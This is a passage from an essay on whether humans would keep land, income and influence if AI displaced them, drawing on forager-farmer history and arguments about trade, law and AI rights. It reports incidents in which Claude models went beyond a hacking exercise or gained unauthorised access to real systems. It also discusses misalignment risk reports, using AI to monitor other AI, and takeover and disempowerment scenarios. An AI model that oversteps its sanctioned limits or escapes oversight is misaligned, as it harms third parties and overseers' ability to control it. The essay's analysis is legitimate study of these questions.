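This forecast is open to doubt. *Gradual Disempowerment* may put too much weight on governments' need for workers, since rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners who will never work again, although pensioners do vote and have relatives who work. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. That is a lot to assume, because millions of people who had lost their jobs but still had their votes could interrupt it. They would find this easiest early on, before they had lost much else, but they would also have the least reason to do it then, just as foragers had the least reason to resist farming when there was only one farming village nearby.

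### Being worth trading with

Barnett's case for peace relies heavily on trade. He disputes the common belief that a vastly more powerful being will wipe out a weaker one instead of bargaining with it. He argues that people would gladly supply mosquitoes with stored cattle blood if the mosquitoes would agree to stop biting, because this would cost less than exterminating them. The deal is impossible because nobody can negotiate with mosquitoes, not because they are weak. Humans and AIs can negotiate, so they should be able to trade.

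Foragers and farmers could negotiate too, and in many places they traded meat for grain. But farmers who could have kept buying meat often cleared the forest instead, because the land was worth more to them than the trade. So being able to negotiate doesn't ensure a bargain that is good for both sides.

Much the same is true of the argument that war is wasteful. In the discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, one commenter writes that a large share of social scientists, perhaps most, consider war more wasteful and riskier than trade, at least between rational parties who are well informed and able to negotiate. The commenter thinks that, on this view, it makes sense to expect AIs to compromise with us. Suppose a valley is worth 12 to the foragers who live there and 20 to the farmers next door. The farmers would certainly win a fight but would lose 5 in it,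 so they will pay up to 5 to avoid one. The foragers would lose the valley either way, so they might take 3 and leave. Nobody dies, and both sides do better than in a war. But the foragers have given up something worth 12 for 3, and if the farmers had been better fighters, they could have offered the foragers even less.

So the argument supports Barnett's prediction of peace, but the terms of the peace depend on who would have won.

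Economists have a more hopeful principle, comparative advantage, which is that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. For example, a robot might be able to make 20 machine parts a day, each worth 10, or pack 200 boxes. A man can pack 10 boxes a day or make one part in ten days. When the robot packs boxes, its owner gives up 200 a day in machine parts, or 1 per box, so the owner will pay the man up to 1 a box to do the packing. The man can then earn up to 10 a day, compared with 1 a day from making parts. Both sides gain, even though the robot packs twenty times as fast.

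Suppose a man earns 10 a day packing boxes and his food and shelter cost 5, so he lives quite well. Then companies build many more robots and data centres, buy farmland for solar panels, and compete with households for electricity. His food and shelter now cost 15 a day. He still gains from trading, because without the packing job he would earn 1, but he is short by 5 every day. Comparative advantage guarantees that it pays to employ him at some wage, but it doesn't guarantee that he can live on that wage. His wage may also fall, since cheaper robots would make packing a box cost less than 1.

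Barnett accepts that this could happen. In 2025 he published an article titled *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can.) His optimism about people's living standards therefore has to rest on something other than wages. When a reader asked what would happen if AIs legally bought up farmland until people could no longer feed themselves, Barnett replied that this would be bad, but that AI would create so much wealth that providing for everyone would probably be very easy.

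If AI made farming so productive that food and shelter cost 5 a day again, the man could live on 10. For that to happen, AI would have to improve the food supply faster than it drives up the price of land and energy, and nobody knows whether it will.

Barnett expects people to live on charity, welfare payments, help from relatives, interest, dividends, the sale of what they own, and jobs where customers prefer a human, such as childcare. Only those jobs depend on people being useful, while the other income depends on generosity or the law. Trade is therefore a small part of his account of how people would support themselves, though it may explain why AIs would not attack us.

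The forager record shows the risk of relying on being useful to a more powerful group. On cattle stations in northern Australia, Aboriginal stockmen worked for little or no pay, but many could stay on their own country because the owners needed them. In the late 1960s they won the right to equal wages, around the time owners began mustering cattle with helicopters and trucks. Many owners dismissed their Aboriginal workers, and whole families had to move to camps on the edge of town. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to wages and how much to machines. Either way, the families lost their homes when the owners no longer found it worthwhile to employ them.

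### Rights that the stronger side respects

In his 2009 blog post *Prefer Law To Values*, Robin Hanson argued that people worry too much about whether future robots will share our values. He compared humanity to someone choosing a foreign country to retire to. She needs her new neighbours to obey the law and leave her savings alone, but they don't have to love her or share her tastes. Robots would want laws to protect their property from one another. If the same laws protected human savings, robbing the humans would make every robot's property less secure.

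In Hanson's picture, humans live on their capital instead of wages, which could work well for anyone who has some. Savings of 50,000 that return 3% a year provide about 4 a day, which wouldn't feed the man in the packing example. If AI pushed returns up to 30%, the same savings would provide about 41 a day, and he could pay the 15 a day for food and shelter with plenty left over. The great many people with no savings would get nothing at either rate.

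*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) objects that a new kind of economy changes what counts as capital. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital mostly meant farmland. A landowner in 1750 who expected his family to dominate the country forever would have been wrong, since the new fortunes came from factories and railways. But many landed families stayed comfortable for generations while they lost their power, so this is better evidence that owners of old capital lose influence than that they starve. People today can also spread their risk by buying shares in many kinds of company, though AIs may eventually start companies that don't sell shares to humans.

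Australia is a harder case for Hanson. For about two centuries, Australian courts protected settlers' land titles against other settlers while treating the continent as unowned before settlement. The High Court rejected this doctrine only in 1992, in a case brought by Eddie Mabo and other Torres Strait Islanders. Settlers' property stayed secure throughout, so a legal system can evidently deny a whole people's property rights for a very long time without making anyone else's property less safe.

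Humans start from a better position than Aboriginal Australians did, because the legal system that AIs would join already recognises their deeds and bank accounts. Excluding humans would mean cancelling those rights, which makes expropriation harder but not impossible. The Cherokee, who were farmers, had a written constitution and the help of American lawyers, and in 1832 the United States Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their territory. Six years later, soldiers forced most of them out anyway, and thousands died.

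The law is also only as reliable as the people or AIs who can change it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) thinks AI might create superabundance and unprecedented human freedom, but also considers a less likely future in which it concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. In that future, humans who lived on dividends might have legal property rights but no way to defend them.

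In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed that humans protect themselves by giving AIs rights. They argue that humans and AIs with conflicting goals would otherwise be in a prisoners' dilemma, like the two bands deciding whether to farm. Suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks, 4 if only it attacks, 0 if only the other attacks, and 1 if both attack. Both then attack, and each gets 1.

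Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. AIs and humans could then trade over long periods, which would make peace worth more to both. If trade raises each side's payoff from peace by 2, to 5, while a successful attack still yields 4, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. However, a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0, so each side needs some reason to trust the other.

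They don't think that simply banning cruelty to AIs, as laws do for some animals, would help much. An AI with only that protection would gain little from keeping the peace, while one that owned property and had contracts to fulfil would have a lot to lose from war.

This is a clever proposal, but it works only while AIs gain enough from dealing with humans. If AIs become so capable that trade with us adds only 0.5 to their payoff, peace is worth 3.5 to them and a successful attack is worth 4, so the dilemma returns. The man who packs boxes is in this position, because his work is worth 10 a day while the land and electricity he lives on could earn someone else 15.

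The proposed property rights for AIs could make war less likely but absolute disempowerment through peaceful displacement more likely. An AI that can own property has less reason to steal, but it can also outbid people for farmland and keep what it buys. Thousands of copies working day and night could save money much faster than any family. Barnett would accept this tradeoff because he thinks people will be rich enough to manage. Someone who doubts that might support contracts for AIs but limit how much land or power supply they could own.

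### Living where nobody else wants the land

Foragers who kept their independence longest often lived in marshes, deserts or dense forest. The terrain protected them without a treaty or goodwill, but only until somebody found a use for the land, as sheep farmers did in Bushmanland.

Humans on Earth have no equivalent of the marsh. They live where there is fresh water, flat ground and a mild climate, which also suit data centres and factories. Moving to the desert wouldn't help much, since deserts are good places for solar panels.

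There is more hope if AIs can build in space. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so they might get nearly everything they wanted without touching the planet. They would then give up almost nothing by leaving it alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent opponent of building superhuman AI, replied in a 2024 essay that a sacrifice being small is not a reason to make it. A billionaire with 170 billion dollars could give a stranger the same fraction of his fortune, about 77 dollars, but he wouldn't normally do so just because the stranger asked.

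Yudkowsky's reply shows that having plenty doesn't make anyone generous, but also that we would need very little generosity. If AIs cared about humans even slightly, they might leave us a planet, just as some billionaires would give away 77 dollars without much thought. But AIs would need the Earth's materials and energy before they could build much elsewhere, so the planet would be most valuable to them at the start.

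### The stronger side's goodwill

Some colonists and officials felt goodwill towards foragers, and at the Cape it probably saved lives. But it didn't save the foragers' land there or in Victoria, because those who meant well were few or far away, and local colonists needed to make a living.

Goodwill could do more for humans than it did for the San, because developers can try to train it into AI. There is now some evidence about how well they succeed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or habits that the developers didn't intend. The company argues that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, and that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects everything they do and that nobody has noticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with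 training processes deliberately designed to produce bad behaviour, and tests of the finished models. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was probably low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based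 only on an internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it asked for minor changes in wording and method and removed nothing.

For anyone hoping for goodwill from AI, METR's reason matters more than its verdict. Foragers who outnumbered the first farmers seven to one were probably fairly safe too, but they couldn't tell from that how the farmers would treat them later, because peace with a weaker neighbour is weak evidence of its good intentions.

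The models may not stay weak for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), based on much greater access, again agrees that the risk from the July models was low. It adds that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Tests that went wrong also provide evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. They had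 also asked it to break into something, so this isn't evidence that it wanted to hurt anyone. It shows that a capable model can pursue an assigned goal past the limits its users had in mind. A farmer's cattle did roughly the same to the San's water, although the cattle couldn't have understood the limits.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious beyond the fourth, which Anthropic already knew about. That is fairly reassuring about how often such incidents happen. But the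 first search had missed a case, and in the second, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, so Anthropic was relying on one of its models to catch misbehaviour by others.

This evidence suggests that developers can produce AI that behaves well most of the time, but can't yet show that it would go on doing so if it no longer needed us. Even if they could show this, they might not prevent gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that every AI could faithfully do what its own user wanted while people as a whole lost influence. An AI that buys farmland for its employer, and deals honestly with the farmer selling it, has done nothing its developer would call misaligned. Anthropic's report does not cover this kind of lawful loss of influence. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report deals with three dangers: misalignment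 in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

### Expecting peace, arranging it or refusing

It would be reasonable to expect peace if AIs kept gaining more from dealing with humans than from fighting them, or if outside testers could confirm that AIs valued human lives even when they were strong enough to do without us. The case for peace is decent in the short run, since AI systems still depend on people for power stations, chips and repairs, but it weakens as robots take over that work. This case also gives people no reason to expect a good income or a vote that counts, so even someone confident of peace shouldn't be content with whatever happens.

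Trying to arrange a good peace with AI makes more sense if humans can still set the terms, and at present they can. Most foragers who kept some land needed help from a distant court or government they didn't control. Humans now control the courts and governments, but they would have to use them before losing that control. For example, they could give everyone a share in AI companies while wages still provide most people's income, reserve enough farmland and electricity for human needs, or give AI testers the right to publish their findings without the developer's permission.

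It would also help to know how much influence people were losing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, separately from labour and ordinary capital, and the share of major company decisions that AIs mostly make. A government that tracked these figures could set limits in advance. But Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

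This approach suits someone who thinks AI's benefits are large, that its risks are manageable, and that governments can enforce an agreement on companies that would rather ignore it. If governments can't enforce it, the reserved farmland could be lost, as Bushmanland was.

Refusing succession is reasonable if nobody can reliably check an AI's values, if protections would last only as long as humans were useful, or if people care more about running their own affairs than about being comfortable. A country that refused could still use AI to develop medicines while forbidding it to own land, command soldiers or make laws. Barnett thinks that a pause would not meaningfully reduce the risk of a violent takeover, and that the risk is low enough to accept given that faster progress could save billions of lives. If he is right on both points, a general pause is hard to defend as a way of preventing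 violence, but his objection doesn't apply to a country that keeps developing medical AI and only refuses to hand over power.

He also approves of a peaceful transfer because people would make it willingly. But their consent would mean little unless they could refuse, and could change their minds after agreeing. If people lent AIs land or other resources for a trial period, they might not be able to take them back once the AIs had built on them and controlled law enforcement.
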